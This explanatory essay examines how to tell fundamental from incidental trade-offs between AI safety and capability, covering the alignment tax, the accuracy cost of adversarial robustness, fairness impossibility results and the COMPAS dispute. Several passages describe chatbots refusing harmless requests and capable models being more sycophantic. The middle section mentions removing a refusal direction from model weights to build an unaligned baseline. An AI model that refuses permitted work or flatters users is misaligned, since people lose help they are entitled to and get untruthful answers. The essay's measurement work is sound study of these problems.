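# How to tell fundamental trade-offs from incidental ones in AI safety and capability

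## What a trade-off is and what can make it fundamental

A trade-off is a situation in which getting more of one good means getting less of another. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face trade-offs whenever they try to make a system safer, fairer or harder to fool. A chatbot that declines more dangerous requests may also decline more innocent ones, and an image classifier that withstands tampering may make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. A trade-off is fundamental if it follows from the problem itself, so that no better method will remove it. It is incidental if it exists only because present systems fall short of what is possible. Both kinds can produce identical test results, so people may mistake one for the other and give up on a solvable problem or spend years on an insoluble one.

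### Observed and attainable frontiers

Suppose a laboratory has built five systems, A to E, and scored each from 0 to 100 on safety and on capability, meaning how well the system does its work. A new training method later produces a sixth system, F. The scores are invented.

| System | Safety | Capability | Before F | After F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | on the frontier | on the frontier |
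| B | 75 | 60 | on the frontier | dominated by F |
| C | 70 | 50 | dominated by B | dominated by B and F |
| D | 50 | 80 | on the frontier | dominated by F |
| E | 45 | 65 | dominated by D | dominated by D and F |
| F | 80 | 82 | not yet built | on the frontier |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose C. Removing C and E leaves three systems, which form the observed frontier, the best combinations of the two goods that any system built so far has reached. Moving along the frontier improves one score only by lowering the other. For example, moving from B to D raises capability by 20 points and lowers safety by 25.

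F beats both B and D on both scores, so the trade-off between B and D was incidental. A conflict remains between A and F, where gaining the last 10 points of safety means losing 42 points of capability, and the table doesn't show whether a seventh system would remove that conflict too. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a study of accuracy against efficiency in language models, includes a short proof that every finite set of systems has exactly one such frontier. Any comparison will therefore have a frontier, and it will slope downward whenever no single system is best on both scores, so finding one is not evidence of a law of nature.

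*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) measured a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model works with simulated tools (to free space on a full disk, for instance) and receives a separate score for each. Plaut trained four openly available models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other in both orders, and for both at once. The results, including those from training for both at once, fell near a single downward-sloping line that accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Yet some behavior in the training data scored above that line. Agents that used their tools to gather information and then offered the user clear options without acting usually scored perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness.

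Better combinations than the observed ones were evidently possible, at least for some system. The attainable frontier consists of the best combinations that any system could reach, given what one holds fixed. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, give an exact version for classifiers that must treat groups of people alike. Choose a measure of unfairness between groups and a largest permitted gap, α. Then define

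F(α) = the highest accuracy of any classifier whose gap is at most α.

The maximum is taken over every possible classifier and assumes unlimited data and computing power. At α = 1 the fairness condition no longer restricts the choice of classifier, so F(1) is the best accuracy that the data allow. If F falls as α shrinks, that fall is fundamental for this population and this measure of fairness. If a real classifier with the same gap is less accurate than F(α), the difference is incidental.

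The qualification "for this population and this measure" matters because calling a trade-off fundamental is incomplete without specifying what stays fixed. Wang and colleagues fix the data distribution (the pattern of features, outcomes and groups from which the cases come) and let everything else vary. Recording one more useful feature about each person may move the frontier. Similarly, a limit on all models of a certain size may disappear for larger ones.

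### Six sources of a limit

Some conflicts follow from definitions. If parents promise their children equal slices of cake and also slices in proportion to hunger, they cannot keep both promises when one child is hungrier, however well they cut. A proof can reveal this kind of limit, and the only ways to avoid it are to change a definition or find a case where the conflicting conditions do not arise. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on the meanings of "AI alignment", describes a related difficulty in which a realistic intervention may promote alignment in one sense of the term and work against it in another.

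The data distribution can also make a trade-off fundamental. A nurse with only a thermometer cannot separate flu from other fevers, because the temperatures overlap. Lowering the threshold for diagnosing flu catches more cases but raises more false alarms, and a thousand more temperature readings would not help. One can check for such a limit by calculating the best possible performance from the known distribution, or by adding a new kind of measurement. If a throat swab eases the trade-off, the limit came from what the thermometer could measure.

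A trade-off caused by finite data is different, because more of the same data would help. A new café owner who has served thirty people may conclude that no menu pleases both students and office workers, then find one that does after serving three thousand. Researchers can test for this by repeating the same method on larger and larger samples. If the trade-off keeps shrinking, that suggests a shortage of data, but if it levels off, there may be another cause.

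A shortage of computing power can also create a trade-off. A courier with five minutes to plan may have to choose between a short route and punctual deliveries, even though an afternoon of calculation would find a route that offers both. Researchers can test whether computing power is the limit by enlarging the model or training it for longer on the same data. For some problems, they can prove that finding the better solution would take an impractical amount of computation.

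The training method can also cause a trade-off. A tennis player who practices only serves for a month may lose the backhand, while mixed practice would have kept both. The test is to change only the method, keeping the data, model and scoring the same. The training method probably explains Plaut's line, since the better strategies were simple and already in the data. Plaut also notes that methods designed for several objectives might do better than the plain one in the study. However, the evidence does not rule out the modest size of the four models as a cause.

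Finally, bad measurement can create the appearance of a trade-off. If a teacher grades essays by length, pupils who learn to write concisely will seem to get worse. Regrading the same essays by a better standard exposes the mistake. Bad measurement can also hide a conflict. Plaut found that ToolEmu's original instructions for grading helpfulness essentially told graders to judge whether the agent had completed the task safely. A cautious agent would have earned helpfulness points for its caution, so Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions before comparing helpfulness and safety scores.

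A trade-off may have several sources at once, so a good test changes one thing at a time. Misidentifying the source also leads to the wrong remedy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a group whose records have many missing entries, which better data will help more than a more complex model will. But if the chosen type of model cannot represent the group's pattern, more data will not close the gap.

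### Why one success outweighs many failures

"No system can have both" is a claim about every system that the stated conditions allow. It can be refuted by an existence proof, which is a single system or mathematical construction that achieves both goods under those conditions. A failure can't settle the claim in the same way, because it covers only the system that failed. Plaut's experiments covered 480 combinations of model, training order and settings without a clear improvement on both scores together. But all 480 used direct preference optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to 480 independent ones. Failures across a wide variety of methods would be stronger evidence, though still not a proof.

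In computer science, 3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short conditions. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Years of failure to find a faster algorithm supported this hypothesis. In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved it by producing an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than exponential growth (Scott Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*).

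Limits that rest on other unproved limits deserve similar caution. *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2025) showed that multiplying two n-digit binary numbers takes on the order of n log n steps if flipping a square table of bits along its diagonal is as hard as people supposed, which nobody had proved. OpenAI's October releases included algorithms slightly faster than n log n for multiplication and for the Fourier transform, a related calculation. Aaronson does not expect anyone to use the Fourier algorithm in practice soon. A proof that a faster algorithm exists can therefore remove a supposed limit without making everyday computation faster.

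Showing that two goods cannot be combined requires a proof whose assumptions hold in the case at hand. An existence proof, meaning an example of a system that has both goods, is also open to doubt when one of them is safety. A high capability score shows something a system can do, but safety depends largely on what nobody can make it do. A system that appears both safe and capable may therefore still fail under an attack nobody has tried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and notes that the 0.1 percent of failures is the informative part of a 99.9 percent score.

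### The alignment tax

In an August 2019 talk, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" for the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where alignment means roughly that an AI system tries to do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use and notes that Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's entry on the term lists Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities). Yudkowsky's version was about added time, but later writers more often mean lost capability, and many say "safety tax" instead.

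Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested the worry in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question, then compared scores with and without this prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. The same prompt could therefore help or hurt performance, depending on the model and the test. But a prompt is a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still reduce performance.

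Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, separated three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback needed to align the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to regain the lost ability. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 percent (Leike's post gives 40, apparently by counting the first answer as extra).

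These measurements compare particular systems. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterward. A positive result means that the model scored lower after training, but the attainable frontier may lie well beyond both versions. Some papers nonetheless define the tax as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines it as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" bring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, draws a more defensible lesson from the evidence, which is to measure safety and usefulness together without assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

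How to respond to a tax depends on whether it is incidental or fundamental. The EA Forum summary gives Christiano's two responses, which are to get people to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and to reduce it through research. Research can remove an incidental tax. For example, by Leike's account, OpenAI's process for training an assistant from human feedback took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the company could reuse data and code. More research under the same conditions will not help with a fundamental tax. Unless those conditions can be changed, someone has to give up capability or accept the danger.

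Competition makes developers likely to reject safety techniques that reduce performance. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and Leike thought even a 10 percent tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market. But he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose. Some writers argue that every safe system must incur some tax, which makes it more important to know how much of the tax is unavoidable.

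### Four disputes

Researchers have tried to tell fundamental trade-offs from incidental ones in four disputes. The oldest is about fairness in risk scores, such as those courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dispute is over whether one score can meet several reasonable criteria of fairness when the groups it covers reoffend at different rates.

The second dispute is about image classifiers that must withstand an adversary, who may alter an image too slightly for a person to notice. Training a classifier on altered images makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on unaltered ones. Researchers disagree over whether every robust classifier must lose accuracy in this way.

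In assistants such as chatbots, helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness. Askell and colleagues considered this conflict plainly real when a user asks for help with something harmful. Assistants also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but it is less clear why, or how much of this over-refusal better labels or training could remove.

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a model learns something new. Researchers disagree about whether one model lacks room for both skills, or could hold both and loses the earlier one because of the order of training.

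## Measuring the cost against the right baseline

To judge whether a trade-off is fundamental, one must first measure how much safety reduces capability, if at all. That reduction is a difference between two systems, so its size depends on which system is the baseline. Papers on robust image classifiers report clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) and robust accuracy (the share still classified correctly after an adversary alters the images within a set limit). They rarely report the baseline, which is how well an ordinary classifier would have done.

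### What robustness costs an image classifier

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplied the missing comparison for 186 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. These classifiers had been trained on images altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training. The largest group, 98 classifiers, sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The attacks can change each color value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On average, the 98 classifiers got 87.5 percent of the unaltered images right and 53.4 percent of the attacked ones.

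| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) | Held fixed, besides the test images | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 98 against the best ordinary model | 12.0 | nothing | network, training data, tuning, year |
| All 98 against the best ordinary model published by the same year | 11.9 | year | network, training data, tuning |
| 96 against an ordinary model with the same or a similar network | 7.6 | network, roughly | training data, tuning, year |
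| 41 against an ordinary model with exactly the same network | 7.9 | network | training data, tuning, year |
| The 10 most robust against the best ordinary model | 5.9 | nothing | network, training data, tuning, year |

A company choosing a classifier can pick the best of each kind, so the last row comes closest to what it would give up. A researcher who wants to know what adversarial training does to a network needs the matched comparisons. The 12-point figure is a poor guide for both, because it compares the average of good and bad robust models with the single best ordinary one, which scores 99.5 percent. The gap shrinks by roughly a third when the networks compared are similar.

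The ten most robust models average 93.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images, only about 2 points below the 96 percent scored by the typical ordinary network in the matched comparison. This may understate the gap, because the most robust of the ten is far larger than the network that scored 96 percent, and a larger ordinary network might score higher.

One weakness of the study is that 94 of its 184 matches pair a robust model with a related network, because nobody had published a score for an ordinarily trained version of the same network. Bunzel matched WideResNet-70-16, a popular choice for robust training, to the smaller WideResNet-40-8. As a result, one robust WideResNet-70-16 appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points under a milder limit on the adversary. On CIFAR-10 with the standard limit, the exact matches alone give nearly the same average as the full set, so the approximations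 probably matter little there.

Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. About a quarter of the 98 robust models learned from extra images, which may hide some of the accuracy they lost in becoming robust. The best ordinary models can also benefit from extra images. On ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, robust models lose an average of 17.9 points compared with the best ordinary model, but 8.5 compared with matched networks. The best ordinary model, CoCa, learned from billions of images outside ImageNet, yet it apparently still tops the study's list of models trained without extra data.

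The averages also include models from 2018 to 2024. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 average 84.6 percent accuracy on unaltered images and those from 2024 average 91.4 percent, while the best score by an ordinary model stayed at 99.5 percent. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 8, so an average over all years overstates how much accuracy newer methods lose. The improvement also suggests that some of the earlier loss was incidental.

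### Two gaps that look alike

Readers of robustness papers can easily confuse two differences:

gap under attack = the robust model's clean accuracy − its robust accuracy

cost of robustness = the ordinary model's clean accuracy − the robust model's clean accuracy

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly and 75.3 percent under attack. The accuracy lost to robustness is the 5.9 points by which it trails the best ordinary model on unaltered images, not the 18.3 points it loses under attack.

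Only the cost of robustness measures a trade-off, because it compares what a developer gets with and without robust training. The gap under attack compares a single model's accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. It can never be negative, since an adversary who can alter an image can also leave it alone. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 95 percent of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. Its gap is 95 points, yet it has given up no clean accuracy for robustness. If 10 percent of the images are cats, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything has no gap, because it gets 10 percent right with or without an attack. A large gap means that attacks often succeed, which is a good reason to improve the defense, but it doesn't measure how much clean accuracy the defense gives up.

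Measuring how much performance a classifier loses through robust training doesn't show why it loses it. One explanation is that robust training discourages the classifier from using faint patterns that are informative but easy to tamper with.

### Comparing a language model with its unaligned twin

For a language model, the natural baseline is the same model without its safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) created this baseline for four models by copying each one and removing from the copy's weights a single direction associated with refusing requests. Another language model then judged whether the original or the copy gave the more helpful answer in each of six languages. The cost was the share of comparisons that the copy won. Without the copies, a poor answer in Thai might have been due to the model's weak Thai rather than its safety training.

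Ordinary tests of knowledge or reasoning rarely trigger a model's safety behavior, so they can miss how much safety training reduces helpfulness. Yoon and colleagues therefore used harmless questions that sound sensitive. The loss of helpfulness was larger in most of the other languages than in English, and on two of the three question sets refusals explained little of it. The safety-trained models answered, but often less thoroughly or less practically. Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but its safety training also had little effect there, so a small loss is meaningful only alongside a measure of the safety gained.

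Removing refusals after safety training may not restore the earlier model, which is a reason to compare copies saved before and after training instead. Even that comparison can include more than one difference. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) found that the usual comparison of models' internal activity gives the aligned model a conversational format that the original does not receive. Controlling for the format removed a two- to fourfold exaggeration in one measure of how complex the change was.

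### Why correlations across models cannot settle the matter

Scoring many finished models to see whether the safer ones are less capable takes less work than training twins, but a pattern across models can differ from what happens within each one. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for language models, reports that safety trades off against utility, partly because the models it covers fall into two groups.

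Suppose safety training lowers every model's capability score by 5 points and raises its safety score by 15. A small, a medium and a large model start with capability scores of 40, 60 and 80 and safety scores of 30, 50 and 70. After training, they score 35, 55 and 75 on capability and 45, 65 and 85 on safety. Anyone who sees only the finished models will find that safety and capability are perfectly correlated, even though the training made each model less capable. Conversely, if cautious developers happen to have less money for computing, safer models will be weaker even where safety doesn't reduce capability.

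The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench average 93.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 87.5 percent for the 98 models overall. All ten are still less accurate than the best ordinary model.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of such correlations, addressed a different question, whether developers could pass off ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They used this combination, which captured about 71 percent of the variation among chat models, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between capability and each safety benchmark.

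Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Other correlations were negative. More capable models were more prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with a correlation of −0.67. These results are good evidence about what the benchmarks measure, but they don't show that safety comes without a trade-off or that a given model must lose safety to gain capability.

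Ren and colleagues give the Brier score as an example of a measure that misleads when used to compare different models. It is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. The score combines calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. It may therefore be useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model. Across language models, however, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

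Correlations across a few models are also unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well models recognized harmless activity as harmless with how little of a harmful task they completed. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and avoiding harm, but it was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. The harmful-task score also counts a model as safe if it tries to do harm and fails. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety, but this doesn't show what any one model would lose by becoming safer either.

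A comparison across models can still show that two qualities are distinct. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) studied "task alignment", the ability to work out what a user wants from a vague request. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of making decisions when part of the situation is hidden.) Each of 14 language models talked with a simulated user and ranked 15 possible tasks, one of which was the user's real aim. A model scored 1 if it ranked that task first and 0 if it ranked it last.

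On a shopping test, all 14 models were about equally capable, scoring between 81 and 88 percent once they knew what the task was, but their task-alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Capability varied more on professional and programming tasks, where it explained 43 and 50 percent of the differences in task alignment, respectively. A component independent of capability explained another 39 percent in each case, although the evidence for it was weaker on the professional tasks. Models that did well in one area tended to do well in the others, even after Dai and colleagues adjusted for capability.

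The shopping result is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability necessarily brings poor task alignment, since equally capable models did far better. It doesn't show whether the best of them could improve further without losing something. Testing that requires changing a single model. Dai and colleagues trained one small model on the shopping task, and the share of vague requests for which it ranked the right task first rose from 15 to 24 percent. Comparing that gain with any change in the model's capability after training would test directly for a trade-off.

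### Checks on a measured cost

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if it rests on one benchmark. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small language model to prefer some answers about company filings to others, then tested it on three related skills. The training used a common alignment method, though it had nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. Averaged over eight runs, the model lost 0.6 points at extracting facts, 3.5 at writing instructions for software tools and 30 at sorting questions into categories. Partway through training, the fact extraction score also appeared to fall to 62 percent, but the scoring program was rejecting answers such as "1" where it expected "Item 1". Accepting those answers raised the score to 99 percent.

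Yuan also avoided the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as proof that nothing was lost, since a small test can miss a large loss. Yuan decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points would count as negligible, and required the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie within that range. Fact extraction passed, but writing tool instructions failed because the loss, though only 3.5 points on average, could plausibly have exceeded 5. Such care is unusual. A review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* found that only 16 percent of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

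Before accepting a reported cost, a reader can check five things:

- The baseline should differ from the safer system only in the safety measure under test.
- Both versions should have had the same tuning effort. For ImageNet, Bunzel took ordinary scores from an older training recipe although a better one was available, which makes robustness look cheaper.
- Both should have had the same computing budget. Adversarial training spends part of its budget on creating altered images, and a larger budget might raise both kinds of accuracy.
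- The comparison should cover several training runs and give a range for the loss, with the largest negligible loss fixed beforehand.
- The benchmarks should cover several skills and include harmless requests that may set off safety behavior. Someone should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

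## Reading an impossibility theorem: fairness criteria that cannot all hold

Showing that a trade-off is fundamental requires a proof whose premises hold, not just measurements. The dispute over fairness in risk scores is a good example for learning to check such premises, because the central proof takes a few lines of school algebra.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica accused the tool of bias against Black defendants, and set out its evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with court and jail records, and counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again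 within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders labeled high risk) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders labeled low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (share of those labeled high risk who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

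ProPublica's complaint rested on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get the high-risk label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how such a gap could lead to unequal punishment. If the label adds twelve months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average about 2.6 months longer than white defendants who would not, which is twelve months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

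Northpointe replied with the last row of the table. A high-risk label meant roughly the same thing for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Three criminal justice researchers then made a related argument from ProPublica's own data. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reported that 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants in the low-risk band reoffended. The figures were 53 and 56 percent in the medium band and 73 and 75 percent in the high band. This is approximate calibration, in the loose sense that a given score goes with about the same risk in either group. (In the strict sense, a score of 0.3 must mean a 30 percent risk, but COMPAS scores are not probabilities.)

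Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands, but the choice of cutoff doesn't explain the disparity. When ProPublica counted only the high band, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high risk. Differences in criminal record don't explain all of it either. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrong high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times.

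So the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same records, which could happen even if both calculated correctly. This left open whether a better score could have satisfied both sides.

### Why calibration conflicts with balanced scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score cannot, in general, meet three conditions at once. The score should be calibrated in the strict sense within each group. The average score among people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average among people who do not.

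Take a group whose base rate is p. If 100 of its members receive a score of 0.2, calibration means that 20 of them reoffend, so their scores add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same holds at every other score. The group's average score must therefore equal p. Now let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. Since these two sets of people make up the whole group,

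p = px + (1 − p)y.

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Writing the equation once for each base rate, p₁ and p₂, and subtracting gives

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(x − y).

If the base rates differ, we can divide both sides by p₁ − p₂, which leaves x − y = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0. These averages are possible only if every reoffender scores exactly 1 and everyone else scores exactly 0, which means the score must be a perfect predictor.

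Trying to satisfy all the criteria at once shows why they conflict. Suppose half of one group reoffends, and the score averages 0.7 for those who do and 0.3 for those who do not. The group's overall average is 0.5, as calibration requires. In a second group, 30 percent reoffend. If its reoffenders also average 0.7 and the rest 0.3, the overall average is 0.42, above the true rate of 0.3. Restoring calibration requires lowering scores in the second group, and then people with the same outcome no longer receive the same average score in both groups.

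### The same conflict in yes-or-no labels

Northpointe and ProPublica argued mostly about labels, and Chouldechova's version of the result deals with these directly. It is an identity, true of any group and any label:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, as defined in the table above.

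An example shows where the identity comes from. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, 500 people reoffend, and 70 percent of them, or 350, are labeled high risk. Because the PPV is 0.7, these 350 are 70 percent of everyone labeled high risk, so 500 people have the label and 150 of them do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 150 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 30 percent. If the base rate falls to 0.3 while PPV and FNR stay the same, 210 of the 300 reoffenders are labeled high risk. They are 70 percent of the 300 people with the label, and the other 90 are among the 700 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate falls to 90/700, or about 13 percent.

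A better predictor would shrink this gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the two false positive rates are 10 percent and about 4 percent. But the ratio between them is still 2.3 to 1. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, they cancel out of the ratio, which depends only on the base rates. Improving the predictor therefore leaves the ratio unchanged until there are no false positives.

With Broward County's base rates, this ratio would be about 1.6 to 1. The actual ratio was 1.9 to 1, mainly because COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Chouldechova called the differences in error rates a direct consequence of predictive parity in groups with unequal base rates. The identity does require some difference, but it doesn't determine how large it is or which of the two error rates must differ.

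The theorem shows what would be lost under each option. If the developers had held positive predictive value (PPV) at 59 percent for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have risen from 28 percent to around 70 percent. Equalizing false negative rates and letting false positive rates differ would move the unfairness from one set of people to another. Chouldechova preferred, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity (equal PPV across groups) and equalize both error rates, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group.

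### Checking the premises

Both proofs assume that base rates differ. A gap of 12 points among some 6,000 people is too large to be due to chance, but it is a gap in arrests, which may not match the gap in reoffending. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the figures then available. If police catch offenders from one group more often, two groups that reoffend equally could show different arrest rates. Evidence that the groups reoffend at equal rates would falsify the premise for reoffending. The theorem would then no longer rule out a score that predicted reoffending fairly in all three ways, though it would still apply to predictions of arrest. Even with equal base rates, a score that meets all three conditions may not be useful. Giving everybody the same score would meet them, but it wouldn't separate people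 who are likely to reoffend from people who aren't.

Imperfect prediction is the safest of the three assumptions. It would be false only if the recorded facts about each defendant determined the outcome, so that no reoffender had exactly the same recorded facts as someone who did not reoffend. COMPAS was far from that accurate. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risks correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

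The third premise, exact equality, is stricter than any court needs, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Relaxing exact equality to near equality therefore doesn't remove the conflict. How large a gap must remain in a particular court has to be measured, and whether that gap matters is a judgment.

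None of the premises concerns the amount of data, the computing power or the training method. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that whoever designs the score already knows the exact probability of reoffending for every combination of recorded facts, which no finite amount of data could supply. The score may be any rule for turning those facts into numbers, including one that uses the person's group or one that a judge applies without writing it down. A larger model trained for longer on more records is still a rule of this kind. New information about each person could narrow the gap by bringing prediction closer to perfect, but the gap would close only if prediction became perfect.

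The conflict is therefore fundamental for these definitions whenever the groups' base rates differ. But a more accurate tool than COMPAS might have made fewer errors of both kinds in both groups, while still failing one of the criteria.

### The same result in 1971

The theorem was less new than it seemed in 2016. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces most of the competing criteria to American research on educational and employment tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had outlawed discrimination by larger employers and federally funded universities, and researchers wanted to know whether hiring and entrance tests broke the law.

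T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts too much or too little success for members of some group. Her criterion is close to calibration, and it underlies the professional standards that Flores and colleagues appealed to in 2016. Robert Thorndike objected that a test could meet Cleary's criterion and still exclude too many capable people from the lower-scoring group. He wanted the number of people accepted, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same for every group.

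In 1971 Richard Darlington put both ideas into the language of correlations. Write r(group, score) for the correlation between group membership and test score, and so on. Then

Cleary: r(group, score) = r(group, success) / r(score, success)

Thorndike: r(group, score) = r(group, success)

The two criteria can agree only if the test predicts success perfectly (r(score, success) = 1) or the groups succeed equally often (r(group, success) = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. In other cases the criteria can differ widely. If group and success correlate at 0.2, and score and success at 0.5, a fair test must correlate with group at 0.4 according to Cleary but at 0.2 according to Thorndike. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Darlington's translation of Cleary's criterion, which his proof relies on, works only if group, score and success jointly follow a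 normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection* (1973) proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of acceptance in every group, which amounts to equal false negative rates. In the same year, Robert Linn described what is now called predictive parity, without endorsing it. By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had considered equality of both error rates, so the criteria on each side of the COMPAS dispute were already forty years old when it began. Research nearly stopped after that, and Cole wrote in 2001 that three decades of work had produced no clear way to show that a test was fair or unfair. Proving that the criteria conflicted had not helped anyone choose between them, and several of the researchers had said at the time that the choice depended on values.

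### Longer lists of criteria

Darlington's proof and its successors each concern a particular combination of criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can settle whether a system is fair. If two groups' data differ in any way, then even when they satisfy every criterion on the list, they violate another criterion that is not on it.

Each criterion here compares the average of some quantity between the groups. If everyone in one group scores 50 on a test, while half of the other group scores 40 and half scores 60, the average scores are equal, but a pass mark of 55 would admit nobody from the first group and half of the second. One could add equal pass rates at 55 as a criterion, but two groups could satisfy both criteria and still differ in some other way.

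The proof represents the whole difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction, and is zero when the vector is perpendicular to that direction. Even if every criterion on the list is zero, the vector still has some length because the groups differ, so a criterion that measures along the vector itself will be above zero.

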